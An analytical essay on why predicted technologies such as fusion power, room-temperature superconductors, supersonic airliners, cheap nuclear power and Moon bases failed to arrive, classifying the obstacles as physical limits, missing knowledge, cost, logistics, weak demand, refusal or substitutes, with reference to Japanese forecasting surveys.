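Yokoo found that older surveys had more fully realized topics, but that the share of unrealized topics, about 30%, was no smaller in older surveys. Yokoo concluded that these topics either could not be realized within a few decades or no longer served a purpose. If so, extra time mostly completes technologies that have already partly arrived and does little for the rest. That would weaken the case for giving a technology better than even odds on the grounds that AI could fit a century of research into ten years.

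The grades from different years can be roughly compared. When each survey was about twenty years old, the unrealized share averaged 29%. By the winter of 2009–10, the first survey was 38 years old and the second 32, yet the panels still graded about 30% of all topics as unrealized. That figure is rounded, so the change could be a few points in either direction. *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), a later study by the same institute, 未来工学研究所, describes the 2009–10 result as about two thirds realized. If the 2009–10 panels graded more strictly, that would also have hidden some late arrivals.

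Most of the failed topics also came up in more than one of the five surveys. In 1971, for example, the experts expected a comprehensive traffic control system for big cities by 1983. In 1977 they expected it by 1996, and in 1992 they expected a similar system by 2003. A single technology can therefore count as a failure in several surveys, which helps keep the unrealized share steady from one survey to the next.

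Other topics had become pointless, so more time will not make them come true. In 1992 the experts expected a network based on ISDN, a system for carrying voice and data over digital telephone lines, to link almost every country by 2004. People got the services they wanted from it through the internet instead, so nobody has a reason to finish the worldwide network now.

Some technologies arrived after the panels had marked them as unrealized, though perhaps only a small share. Yokoo lists 13 important topics from the 1992 survey that were due by 2009 but had not been realized. At least two are ordinary today. Many laptops have storage that writes more than a gigabyte per second, and long-distance optical cables routinely use coherent transmission, which encodes data in the phase of the light as well as its brightness.

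A better test would follow the same failures for longer. The institute's later study partly does this. Its 1,596 topics include 147 earlier failures from the 1992 survey, along with the topics of the 1997 and 2001 surveys. The researchers looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports, sent doubtful topics to a network of experts, and settled the remaining cases with specialists. Again, about 70% of the topics had come true at least in part. This gives some support to the earlier grades, because the method relied less on what panel members knew. But the 147 earlier failures make up only 9% of the topics, so the overall rate does not show how many of them later came true.

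Calendar time is also a poor measure of effort. A technology that nobody works on will be no closer after forty years than after twenty. The Japanese record is therefore evidence against expecting technologies to arrive by themselves, but it does not show what a huge increase in research would have achieved, because that depends on why the technologies failed to arrive.

### The reasons the panels gave

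Technical problems were the most common reason overall. In medicine and health they accounted for more than 75% of the unrealized topics in all five surveys, among them an HIV vaccine and a way to stop cancers spreading. In energy, transport, construction, space and the oceans, cost was also a major reason, and sometimes the most common one.

Substitutes mattered most in communications, where they explained about 30% of the unrealized topics in the fourth and fifth surveys. That figure comes from *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (横尾 2010), the Japanese original of Yokoo's review. The English version leaves out the restriction to communications, so the figure appears to apply to every field.

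These percentages cover only the topics that were not realized. Health and the life sciences had relatively high realization rates, while energy and transport had low ones, even though the medical topics that failed did so mostly for technical reasons.

Technical problems also tend to be the first obstacle developers meet. Nobody finds out whether a treatment is affordable, or whether patients will accept it, until it works. Solving the technical problem might have revealed another obstacle. The panels could give several reasons for one topic, as they did for a target on cancer survival, but they could easily miss an obstacle that nobody had met yet.

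The panels also had little time to investigate. According to NISTEP's *将来社会を支える科学技術の予測調査 第９回デルファイ調査* (2010), the report on the ninth survey, the twelve panels had a total of 135 members. On average, each panel had about 11 members and 360 old topics. Each panel discussed the grades at a single meeting in January 2010, which also had new survey results on the agenda. The members may well have prepared beforehand, but they can hardly have investigated every failure, so their reasons are best read as quick expert opinions.

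### Seven obstacles

The panels' five reasons are too broad for judging what AI might change. "Technical problems" covers both things that physics forbids and things that nobody has worked out yet. "Social problems" covers both nuclear waste disposal, which people oppose, and a new institution for training earth scientists, which presumably nobody wanted to prevent. Splitting each of these categories in two and keeping the other three gives seven obstacles.

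| Obstacle | Meaning | Example from the Japanese surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | A law of nature rules the technology out, or caps its performance below what the job needs | Possibly earthquake prediction months ahead |
| Missing knowledge | No known law forbids it, but nobody knows how to make it work | Industrial products made with room-temperature superconductors |
| Cost | It works, but costs more than its users will pay | Mining metals from the deep seabed |
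| Logistics | It works at an acceptable price, but the suppliers, staff, repairs or agreements to run it widely are missing | A shared database on the condition of roads, railways and power lines |
| Weak demand | Too few people want it, even at a low price | A 1982 forecast of techniques for growing 50% more rice per field |
| Refusal | A law or public opposition stops it | Disposal of high-level nuclear waste |
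| Substitute | Something else did the job first | The worldwide ISDN network |

The database is a topic from the ninth survey, so the prediction had not yet failed. One expert commented that the database was already technically possible, but that the organisations in charge would take time to agree.

Five questions help to assign the obstacle:

1. What worked? Find the best version anyone built and the stage it reached. If nothing worked, look for a law of physics that forbids it and a calculation of how far it falls short. Without those, the obstacle is missing knowledge.
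2. At what cost? Compare the price with what people were paying at the time to get the same job done. If the price was acceptable but nobody could supply, staff or repair the thing on a large scale, the obstacle is logistics.
3. Who wanted it? Look for orders, or for trials that somebody kept paying for. Demand is weak only if few people wanted the technology even when it was cheap. If they wanted it but could not afford it, the obstacle is cost.
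4. Who forbade it? Name the law, the regulator or the public campaign, and check that the ban or protest came before the developers gave up.
5. What replaced it? Check the date here as well, because a rival that appeared after a project had died did not kill it.

ISDN is a simple case. Telephone companies in Japan and many other countries sold working lines, customers clearly wanted digital connections, and governments did not block it. As the panel decided, the obstacle was a substitute, because faster internet connections spread before the worldwide ISDN network was complete.

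The same questions sometimes lead to a different answer from the panel's. In 1987 the experts expected electronic newspapers, broadcast in scrambled form to paying subscribers, to be widespread by 2001. The panel attributed the failure to low need. But many people now read the news on screens, so a better explanation seems to be that the web replaced the broadcasts.

Answers can also go out of date. The panels said that programming a computer by voice, a topic from 1977, had not become practical because there was little need for it. Today people can dictate a request to an AI model that writes the program.

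### Where the labels mislead

The panels gave "technical difficulty" as the reason that both fast storage and room-temperature superconductors had failed to arrive. Engineers solved the storage problem within a few years. In 2009 nobody had a superconductor that worked at room temperature and ordinary pressure, though no known law rules one out. The panels would have given the same reason for a technology that physics forbids, even though research can supply missing knowledge but can't change a physical limit.

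For some topics, experts cannot yet tell whether the obstacle is missing knowledge or a limit on what is possible. Experts in the ninth survey expected that by 2031 somebody would be able to predict the time, place and size of earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more, several months to a year ahead. Such predictions may be impossible if tiny differences deep inside a fault determine when it slips and no instrument can measure them. Otherwise, better theory and instruments might be enough. Until somebody can identify and quantify a limit, "missing knowledge" is the better label, with a note that the obstacle might turn out to be a limit.

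The difficulty may also affect only one way of achieving the goal. The panels judged that large solar cells made of amorphous silicon had failed, for technical reasons, to reach an efficiency of 20%. The equivalent topic in the ninth survey no longer named the material. People can now buy ordinary solar panels made of crystalline silicon that exceed 20%.

A technology can also face several obstacles at once, which are easy to miss when its failure is given a single label. The ninth survey included a forecast that a cheap, durable city at sea, either floating or standing on legs, would be technically possible by 2022. One expert commented that engineers could already build such a city but that cost and durability ruled it out. Others doubted that anyone needed it, thought landfill safer, expected resistance from competing industries, or hoped it would never happen. Together they named cost,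 missing knowledge, weak demand, a substitute and refusal, so cheaper construction alone would probably not have produced the city.

Obstacles can also strengthen each other. The panels blamed a social problem for the failure to dispose of high-level nuclear waste. But when NISTEP asked about a more ambitious form of underground disposal, some experts doubted that anyone could verify its durability or assess the effects of earthquakes in Japan. People have more reason to refuse a waste site when engineers cannot show it will stay safe for thousands of years.

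It is therefore better to record every obstacle that would have blocked the technology by itself. If there are three, and AI has an independent 80% chance of removing each one, the chance that it removes all three is only 51%.

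## Technologies held back by physics or missing knowledge

The laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion machines, which would have to produce energy from nothing or turn the heat of their surroundings into useful work with no other effect. Relativity rules out accelerating a spacecraft past the speed of light, because the energy required grows without limit as it approaches that speed. At 99% of light speed, the spacecraft's kinetic energy is about six times the energy its mass would release if fully converted, and at 99.99% it is about 70 times as much. Greater intelligence would not make either machine possible unless physicists are wrong about these laws.

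Missing knowledge, by contrast, has held back fusion power, room-temperature superconductors and human hibernation. The sun runs on fusion and some primates hibernate, but these examples show only that the processes are possible. The United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion, in 1952, but no fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid.

### The conditions for a burning plasma

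Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be extremely hot for them to collide fast enough to fuse. At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from their atoms. Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because every alternative is much harder to ignite.

Three quantities determine whether the plasma can keep itself hot:

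- **Temperature.** A deuterium–tritium reactor needs roughly 150 million °C.
- **Density.** The more nuclei there are in each cubic metre, the more often they collide.
- **Confinement time.** This measures how well the plasma holds its heat. It is the heat in the plasma divided by the rate at which heat leaks out, so a machine can run for minutes with a confinement time of one second.

ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the US energy research agency of the time, expresses the requirement as density multiplied by confinement time, at a suitable temperature. Physicists now often multiply all three. With temperature in kiloelectronvolts (one is about 11.6 million degrees), the product must reach roughly 3 × 10²¹ for the plasma to stay hot without outside heating. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, should hold about 10²⁰ nuclei per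 cubic metre at 13 kiloelectronvolts, with a confinement time of about three seconds. Its product would then be roughly 4 × 10²¹, even though the plasma is about 250,000 times thinner than air. Laser fusion instead crushes a pellet until it is many times denser than lead, for about a ten-billionth of a second.

Researchers also use a simpler measure, Q, the fusion power divided by the heating power put into the plasma. About 80% of the energy from deuterium-tritium fusion escapes with neutrons, and the other 20% goes to helium nuclei that can heat the plasma. So at Q = 1 the helium supplies only a fifth as much heat as the outside heaters. At Q = 5 it supplies as much as they do, and above that the plasma is called "burning" because it mostly heats itself.

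### Seventy years of forecasts

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. At the time, American, British and Soviet scientists were working on it in secret. Plasma proved much harder to hold in a magnetic field than they had hoped, and in 1958 the three countries declassified their research (Dean 2004, *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*). In the late 1960s Soviet researchers announced much better confinement in the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber, and other countries rushed to build their own.

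By 1976 American planners thought they understood fusion power well enough to offer the government a choice of dates for achieving it. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) described five programmes that differed mainly in funding.

| Programme | Pace | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|---|
| I | Basic research at an arbitrary budget | Possibly never |
| II | New projects wait until money is available | Early 21st century |
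| III | Many problems at once, with ample but limited money | 1998 |
| IV | Money is a secondary constraint | Early to mid-1990s |
| V | Every reasonable request met immediately | About 1990 |

The total cost from 1978 to the first demonstration reactor would be about $15 billion in 1978 dollars, or very roughly $75 billion today. The planners warned that the dates also depended on technical results. Government auditors were more cautious and advised Congress not to look to fusion to solve the country's near- or mid-term energy problems (GAO, 1979).

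Congress nevertheless wrote the plan into law in 1980, calling for a 20-year, $20 billion effort. The energy crisis then eased, and the government never carried out the law. In 1990 another panel proposed 2025 as the date for a demonstration plant, assuming the annual budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. According to Dean, the 1996 budget was $244 million. Congress then ordered the closure of the country's largest tokamak and a withdrawal from ITER, which the United States later rejoined.

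According to an old joke, fusion is always 30 years away. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) tested this by fitting curves to 45 statements published between 1985 and 2022. On the curve for a first plant that supplies a grid, fusion was 19.3 years away in about 1992, 28.3 in 2002, 27.8 in 2012 and 17.8 in 2022. The expected date therefore slipped from about 2011 to about 2030 and then to about 2040, where it stayed from 2012 to 2022.

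That would be real progress, but the data are weak. Several of the 45 statements are versions of the joke, and a straight line fitted to the same data shows no statistically significant trend. Takeda also works for a fusion startup, according to his Gizmodo biography.

### The 2022 shot and the machines of 2026

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California, became the first to get more energy out of a fusion reaction than it had put into the fuel target. The lasers delivered about 2 megajoules and the fusion released about 3, but producing the laser beams took some 300 megajoules of electricity, according to EnergyNow (2023). The fusion therefore released only about 1% as much energy as the lasers consumed. A shot in 2025 released 8.6 megajoules, still only about 3% of the 300 megajoules.

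NIF's designers wanted a laser for weapons research and did not try to make it efficient. Newer lasers waste much less electricity. But a power plant would also have to ignite several pellets a second, whereas NIF fires about once a day.

No tokamak had passed Q = 1 by August 2026. The next to try will probably be SPARC, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building in Massachusetts. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive said that month SPARC was about 80% complete. In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) expects it to start operating within months. He is the company's head of content, but he gives a specific reason for confidence. Outside physicists had mainly doubted that CFS could build the magnets, and it has since tested 13 of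 the main ones.

SPARC should produce 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power at a Q above 10, but it will not generate electricity. CFS's next machine, ARC, is meant to do that, and the company plans to connect it to the grid in the early 2030s. CFS has raised $4 billion, about 30% of all the money invested in the fusion industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026).

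Another American company, Helion, has an earlier deadline. It plans to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity by 2028, but in September *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company was hedging on its timeline. Investors seem undeterred, as a week later *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty over fusion startup’s Microsoft* (Stiffler, 2026) reported that they had added to its latest funding round.

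ITER is much bigger and slower. On 26 November 2026 its builders finished installing the seventh of the tokamak's nine modules, lowering the roughly five-storey piece 30 metres into a gap with about five centimetres to spare on each side, according to Xinhua (2026). They expect to install the last two by mid-2027 and then weld the ring shut. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that the sixth module went in almost six months early. But ITER's 2024 schedule still puts the start of research in 2034 and the first deuterium–tritium experiments in 2039. An early schedule had set first plasma for 2016.

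### Why fusion has taken so long

Until the late 1960s, the main obstacle to fusion was missing knowledge. Scientists had money and working magnets, but the plasma leaked out in ways they could not explain. They had to create a new branch of physics to understand it, and over the next two decades tokamaks improved confinement several million-fold. A bigger budget in 1955 might have produced the tokamak some years earlier, but nobody knew then that it was the design to build.

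From about 1980, money mattered much more. By the mid-1990s, three large tokamaks in the United States, Europe and Japan had come close to producing as much fusion energy as they took in as heat. Researchers knew what to build next, but governments did not pay for it. Dean thinks a compact tokamak proposed around 1990 would probably have ignited by 2004. He chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, so he is not a neutral judge, but the gap between the planned and actual budgets is documented.

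NIF gives some idea of what full funding would have achieved. The American defence budget paid for it, and in 2004 its builders were aiming for ignition around 2010. They finished the laser in 2009 but took until 2022 to ignite a pellet, because the implosions were less uniform than their computer models had predicted. The "aggressive" 1976 programme needed three more machines after the tokamak then under construction. If each had run six years late, half of NIF's delay, the demonstration reactor would have arrived in about 2016 instead of 1998. A lack of money therefore probably explains why there is no demonstration plant today, but the original dates were unrealistic even with full funding.

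The size of the experiments then slowed every step. Larger tokamaks hold heat better, so researchers who wanted a higher Q had to build a bigger machine, and ITER became so expensive that governments had to share the cost. The American and Soviet leaders agreed in 1985 to cooperate on it, nearly 50 years before it will start research.

Stronger magnets offer a way around this, because the fusion power from each cubic metre of plasma rises with roughly the fourth power of the magnetic field, other things being equal. SPARC's field of 12.2 tesla is about 2.3 times ITER's 5.3, which allows some 28 times as much power per cubic metre. SPARC's magnets use tape made from high-temperature superconductors, which work at higher temperatures than older superconductors but still far below freezing. *Review of commercial nuclear fusion projects* (2023) credits this tape with overcoming earlier limits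 on reactor design. Physicists discovered the first of these materials in 1986, but they are brittle ceramics, and CFS did not prove its first large magnet until 2021. Some of the delay that seems due to reactor size was therefore also due to the lack of a better material.

The reactor wall also has to survive years of bombardment by fast neutrons, and the plant has to make its own tritium from lithium, because the world has very little. Nobody has demonstrated either at the scale of a power plant. SPARC's pulses will last only about ten seconds, so even complete success would leave both problems unsolved. If they are solved, cost could become the obstacle.

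### Room-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. One that worked at room temperature and ordinary pressure would allow power lines without losses and powerful magnets without refrigeration. According to Yokoo, the experts in Japan's national survey in 1992 expected such materials to be in extensive industrial use by 2008.

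Theory does not rule out room-temperature superconductors. For years many physicists thought that superconductivity would stop at about 30 or 40 kelvin (around −240 °C). Ceramics containing copper oxide exceeded that supposed limit in 1986 and 1987, and by 1993 one of them worked at 133 kelvin (−140 °C). Physicists still do not agree on why these ceramics superconduct at such high temperatures. Kostya Trachenko and colleagues calculated in 2025 that the basic constants of physics allow superconductivity at several hundred kelvin, a range that includes room temperature (about 295 kelvin).

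The prospects are worse for the kind of superconductor that physicists understand best, in which vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs. Also in 2025, Kun Gao and colleagues analysed calculations for more than 20,000 metals and found that faster vibrations tend to come with weaker binding. They concluded that this mechanism is extremely unlikely to work at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Their result does not rule out other mechanisms, such as whatever mechanism operates in the copper oxides.

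Superconductivity near room temperature is much easier to achieve under high pressure. Several laboratories have confirmed that lanthanum hydride, a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen, superconducts at about 250 kelvin (−23 °C). But it needs about 1.7 million atmospheres, nearly half the pressure at the centre of the Earth. Researchers produce this pressure by squeezing a speck of the material between two diamonds. In 2025 a Chinese group reported superconductivity at 298 kelvin in a related compound at even higher pressure. The main task now is to reach similar temperatures without the high pressure.

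Two groups claimed in 2023 to have found room-temperature superconductors. In March, Ranga Dias and colleagues reported one, a lutetium compound at about 10,000 atmospheres, but other laboratories could not reproduce the result and *Nature* retracted the paper in November. In July, a South Korean team claimed that a lead compound called LK-99 superconducted at ordinary pressure, even above the boiling point of water. Within weeks, other researchers had made purer samples that were insulators. They traced the sudden drop in resistance to an impurity, copper sulphide, and the samples' partial levitation to ordinary magnetism.

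AI has made finding candidate materials much faster. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and rated about 380,000 of them as stable. Laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. The same week, researchers in Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, although outside chemists who rechecked the data argued that none of them was new. In 2025 Microsoft published MatterGen, which designs materials with specified properties. Researchers made one of its designs and measured its stiffness at 169 gigapascals, against a target of 200.

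None of these projects produced a superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure. A stable crystal does not necessarily superconduct, and no accepted theory of the copper oxides would let a computer screen candidates reliably. Missing knowledge was the obstacle in 1992 and still is. So far, AI has helped more with listing possible materials than with explaining which would work. Even a discovery might not lead quickly to products, since the copper oxides were first used in a large fusion magnet 35 years after they were discovered.

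### Human hibernation

Judges rated the two predictions of human hibernation among the four worst on the 1967 list, yet many other mammals hibernate every winter. The arctic ground squirrel cools to just below 0 °C and cuts its metabolism to a few percent of normal, warming up briefly every two or three weeks. Black bears cool by only a few degrees but still reduce their metabolism by about three quarters. They go months without food and lose little muscle. The fat-tailed dwarf lemur of Madagascar, a primate, can hibernate for seven months.

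After a cardiac arrest, doctors sometimes keep a patient at about 33 °C for a day, and for some heart operations they cool the body to about 20 °C and stop the circulation for around half an hour. In hibernation, an animal's metabolism slows first and its temperature then falls. Medical cooling reverses this order, and the patient's body responds by shivering, which doctors have to suppress with drugs. At 33 °C the patient's metabolism drops by perhaps a quarter, far less than a bear's does at a similar temperature. Deeper cooling can stop the heart, and long periods in bed waste muscle and bone and encourage blood clots.

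Researchers have found part of the mechanism that triggers hibernation. In 2020 two groups showed that activating certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, puts mice into a state resembling torpor, the short-term version of hibernation. One group got a similar response in rats, which do not normally enter torpor. In 2023 another team produced a milder version in rats by applying ultrasound through the skull. Human brains may contain similar neurons, but nobody has shown that activating them would have the same effect.

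The switch alone would not be enough, because hibernators also protect their hearts, muscles and brains in ways that biologists only partly understand, and people may lack some of those defences. Missing knowledge was therefore the obstacle in 1967, and it still is. Weak demand probably slowed the research, since the best-known use is for long space voyages that nobody has made. Doctors would have more use for a safe state lasting hours or days, which could give them time to treat strokes or severe injuries.

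## Technologies that worked but were too costly, unwanted or refused

Supersonic airliners, nuclear power stations and flying cars have all been built, and astronauts have lived on the Moon for up to three days at a time. Unlike fusion power, these technologies worked, but high prices, too few customers, supply problems or public opposition kept them from spreading as their promoters expected.

### Supersonic airliners

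Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound, and President Kennedy announced an American rival the next year. Forecasters expected a large market. Estimates of Concorde's sales ranged from 100 to 500, according to *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* (1980), by the US Office of Technology Assessment. Studies for the Federal Aviation Administration eventually estimated that the American aircraft would sell more than 800.

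Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003. Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* counts 20 aircraft, only 14 of which entered service. The only buyers were Air France and British Airways, both state-owned at the time. Early estimates put development costs between $165 million and $265 million, but the final figure was $3.25 billion.

Fuel was a large part of the problem. Concorde burned about two and a half times as much per seat as the wide-body jets of the late 1970s. *Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market*, a chapter of OTA's study, explains why speed could not make up for this. An aircraft that flies twice as fast can make about twice as many long trips, which spreads the cost of the aircraft and its crew over more passengers, but each trip still needs its own fuel. Around 1970, a supersonic airliner cost 3.6 to 4 times as much to build as an ordinary one of the same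 size, and its total operating costs were 35% to 45% higher even after allowing for the extra trips. Oil prices then quadrupled in 1973–74.

People on the ground objected to the noise of supersonic flight. In 1964 the FAA had military jets make 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City in six months, and 27% of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms. Congress stopped paying for the American airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land. Boeing, which was designing the airliner, had already concluded that it could fly supersonically only over water, which removed about a third of the trips in the original market estimates.

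Cost still looks like the main obstacle. Concorde was allowed to cross the Atlantic at full speed, yet it made money only on the London to New York route. A return ticket cost about £8,300 in 2003, according to *Concorde technical feat financial fiasco* (2019). By shrinking the market, the bans also spread the cost of development over fewer aircraft. In 1980 OTA's *Summary of Findings* estimated that a better supersonic airliner could sell about 400 aircraft between 1990 and 2010 if it could be made profitable and acceptable to the public, but nobody built one.

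The American rules are now changing. In January 2025 the startup Boom Supersonic flew its small test jet, the XB-1, faster than sound. The company also showed that a jet flying high and only slightly faster than sound can keep its boom off the ground, because the warmer air below bends the shock wave back up. In June 2026 the FAA proposed replacing the ban with a noise limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot of extra air pressure at the surface, according to Daleo's *FAA Takes First Steps to Repeal Supersonic Flight Ban* (2026). Airliners designed without regard to the boom would produce 1.5 to 4 pounds, at least 13 times as much. The agency hopes to finish the new rules by mid-2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026).

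Boom Supersonic wants its airliner, Overture, to carry 64 to 80 passengers by about the end of the decade. The company blames Concorde's failure on high fuel consumption and too many seats to fill, and claims that Concorde often flew only a quarter full. OTA's figures for the early years are higher, at slightly under half full on average and about 70% on the North Atlantic. Better engines and a smaller cabin may help, but the new rule will not lower fuel costs.

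### Cheap nuclear electricity

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". By the early 1970s the commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors in 2000. The country had about 100 that year, and they supplied a fifth of its electricity.

In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared the cost of building nuclear plants in several countries, using 2010 dollars and excluding interest. Some American plants begun in the late 1960s cost less than $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity. Those still unfinished at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 eventually cost between about $1,800 and $11,000 per kilowatt. Costs rose much less in France, and in South Korea they fell by about half between 1971 and 2008. Critics objected that the South Korean figures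 came from the industry and that excluding interest makes slow projects look cheaper than they were. Even so, it is hard to attribute such a wide gap to the reactors themselves, since all three countries mostly built versions of the same American design.

In the United States, the obstacle to nuclear power was cost, which rose only partly because of stricter safety rules. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that more than half of the rise in cost between 1976 and 1987 came from things other than the reactor hardware, such as supervising the workforce. Later plants of a given design tended to cost more than the first, the opposite of what happens in most factories. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after 1973, and utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late.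 They cost about $35 billion with interest, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion.

France avoided most of this for a while. A single state utility ordered many reactors of a few standard designs and connected about 40 to the grid in the 1980s. It then had as many as it needed and almost stopped building. When it began another at Flamanville in 2007, logistics was as much an obstacle as cost, because some welds were faulty and suppliers were out of practice. The reactor joined the grid in December 2024, 12 years late and at about four times the first cost estimate.

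South Korea kept building reactors, using the same companies and similar designs, and has sold them to the United Arab Emirates and the Czech Republic. Its main obstacle was political opposition. A president elected in 2017 promised to phase out nuclear power, but his successor reversed the policy in 2022. Germany carried out its phase-out, closing its last three reactors in 2023.

Nuclear electricity is widely used, but the promise that it would be cheap has come true only in some places. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to aim to have ten large new reactors under construction by 2030. Experience at the Vogtle plant in Georgia suggests that their cost will depend on whether the same crews can build several in a row.

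### Moon bases

In 1959 the US Army drew up Project Horizon, a plan for a lunar outpost with 12 soldiers by the end of 1966. It called for 149 rocket launches to set up the base and 64 more in its first full year, over one a week, to deliver about 120 tonnes of cargo. Ten years later, with Apollo succeeding, NASA's planners hoped to have a base on the Moon by about 1980.

Apollo proved that people could land on the Moon, work there and return. But the United States launched only 13 Saturn V rockets, and had decided before the first landing to stop making them. NASA's share of the federal budget fell from 4.4% in 1966 to about 1% in the mid-1970s, and nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972.

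Launch prices did not fall as planners had hoped. In 2021 dollars, a Saturn V put a kilogram into low Earth orbit for about $5,400. The Space Shuttle, which NASA had promoted as a cheap replacement, cost roughly $65,000 per kilogram, partly because it flew far less often than planned. SpaceX's Falcon Heavy later brought the price down to about $1,500.

A rocket bound for the Moon also has to carry fuel for the trip beyond orbit and the landing, so most of what leaves Earth never reaches the surface as cargo. Astrobotic, an American company that builds lunar landers, has advertised delivery at $1.2 million per kilogram. Without recycling, an astronaut needs about 5 kilograms of food, water and oxygen a day, or 1.8 tonnes a year. Delivering that at Astrobotic's price would cost about $2.2 billion a year, so supplying a crew of four would take more than a third of NASA's budget. At $10,000 per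 kilogram, supplying all four would cost $73 million a year, which a government could easily afford.

A base also needs spare parts, and power during nights that last two weeks. Recycling reduces the weight of supplies but adds machinery that someone has to repair. The main obstacle was the lack of a supply line that could run every month for decades, not the price of a single trip, since governments had already paid for individual landings. Once the race with the Soviet Union was over, they also had little reason to pay for such a supply line.

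Cheaper rockets have made a Moon base more plausible, but nobody has built one yet. Private companies have landed small robotic craft on the Moon since 2024, and in April 2026 four astronauts flew around it on NASA's Artemis II mission. An executive order from December 2025 calls for the first parts of a permanent outpost by 2030. SpaceX's planned crewed lander would have to refuel in Earth orbit, which would probably take ten or more tanker flights for each landing. A base would still need a great many launches, though they would be much cheaper than the Army's in 1959.

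### Nuclear explosives for digging

The Atomic Energy Commission started Project Plowshare in 1957 to find peaceful uses for nuclear explosives. The commission proposed using them to blast harbours, canals and mountain passes, and to release natural gas from rock. Kahn and Wiener shared these hopes in their 1967 forecasts.

The explosives were cheap. In 1964 the commission projected a charge of $350,000 for a 10-kiloton explosion and $600,000 for a 2-megaton one, which is 200 times as powerful. They could also dig: the Sedan test in Nevada in July 1962 moved about 11 million tonnes of earth and left a crater 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep. But the test also sent radioactive dust across several states, to Iowa and beyond.

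Fallout gave people a strong reason to refuse. The Inupiat of Point Hope, Alaska, fought a plan to blast a harbour near their village, and the Atomic Energy Commission shelved it in 1962. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 then prohibited any explosion that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders, a serious problem for plans to blast a canal across Central America. A presidential commission studied the canal for five years and in 1970 advised against using nuclear explosives. Three underground tests released natural gas, but it was slightly radioactive and no utility sold it to customers. In 1974 voters in Colorado, where two of those tests had taken place, amended the state constitution to require their approval for any further nuclear explosion, and Plowshare ended in 1977.

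The Soviet Union had a similar programme and far less need to get permission for it. It set off more than 120 peaceful nuclear explosions between 1965 and 1988. Some were useful, such as those that sealed gas wells burning out of control. But Soviet engineers dug very little with them, and gave up a plan for a canal between two rivers after a trial in 1971. Refusal stopped the American programme, but the Soviet experience suggests consent alone would not have made nuclear digging common. Ordinary explosives and earth-moving machines did the same work without leaving the site radioactive. No country has a programme of this kind today.

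### The Picturephone

AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, showed its Picturephone at the 1964 World's Fair in New York. The same year it opened public booths in three cities, where a three-minute video call cost $16 to $27. In 1970 it began selling the service to businesses in Pittsburgh for $160 a month, roughly $1,300 in today's money. The company expected to have 100,000 sets in use by 1975 and a million by 1980.

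AT&T started its Picturephone video-calling service with 38 sets in Pittsburgh. It later cut the price in Chicago to $75 a month, and the number of sets there peaked at 453 in early 1973. Within a few years the service had hardly any customers left.

The picture was small and black and white, but it worked. Sending it over long distances took about as much capacity as 100 ordinary phone calls, which kept the price high. Customers could make video calls only to each other. Thirty-eight sets allow 703 pairs of callers, most of whom had no reason to talk to each other, while an ordinary telephone reached almost everybody.

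Video calls eventually became common on computers and mobile phones that people had bought for other purposes. Manufacturers added cameras to these devices, and the internet carried the pictures at almost no extra cost. Skype introduced video calls in the mid-2000s, and the pandemic made them routine in 2020. By then, callers did not have to persuade anyone else to buy special equipment.

Weak demand is the usual explanation for the failure of AT&T's video calls, and it is right about the 1970s. Cost was also part of the reason, since people wanted video calls once they were nearly free and everyone could receive them. AT&T correctly predicted that people would one day talk face to face over a network, but it was wrong about its product and its dates.

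### Flying cars and air taxis

Regulators certified a flying car, Moulton Taylor's Aerocar, in 1956. Its wings folded into a trailer, so the owner could land at an airport and drive away. Taylor built six. A manufacturer offered to mass-produce the car if Taylor could find 500 buyers, but he found only about 250. The Aerocar was expensive, and its design was a compromise because features that are useful in a car, such as weight, bumpers and wide tyres, make an aeroplane worse. It also still needed a runway and a trained pilot.

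Aircraft that take off vertically don't need a runway, but they need far more power. The minimum power for hovering is *W*√(*W*/2ρ*A*), where *W* is the aircraft's weight in newtons, ρ the density of the air and *A* the area that the rotors sweep. For an aircraft of 2.4 tonnes with six rotors, each 2.9 metres across, this is about 370 kilowatts even with perfect rotors. An electric car uses about 20 kilowatts on a motorway. Halving the rotor area raises the power by about 40%, because the rotors have to push less air downwards at a higher speed, which usually also makes them noisier.

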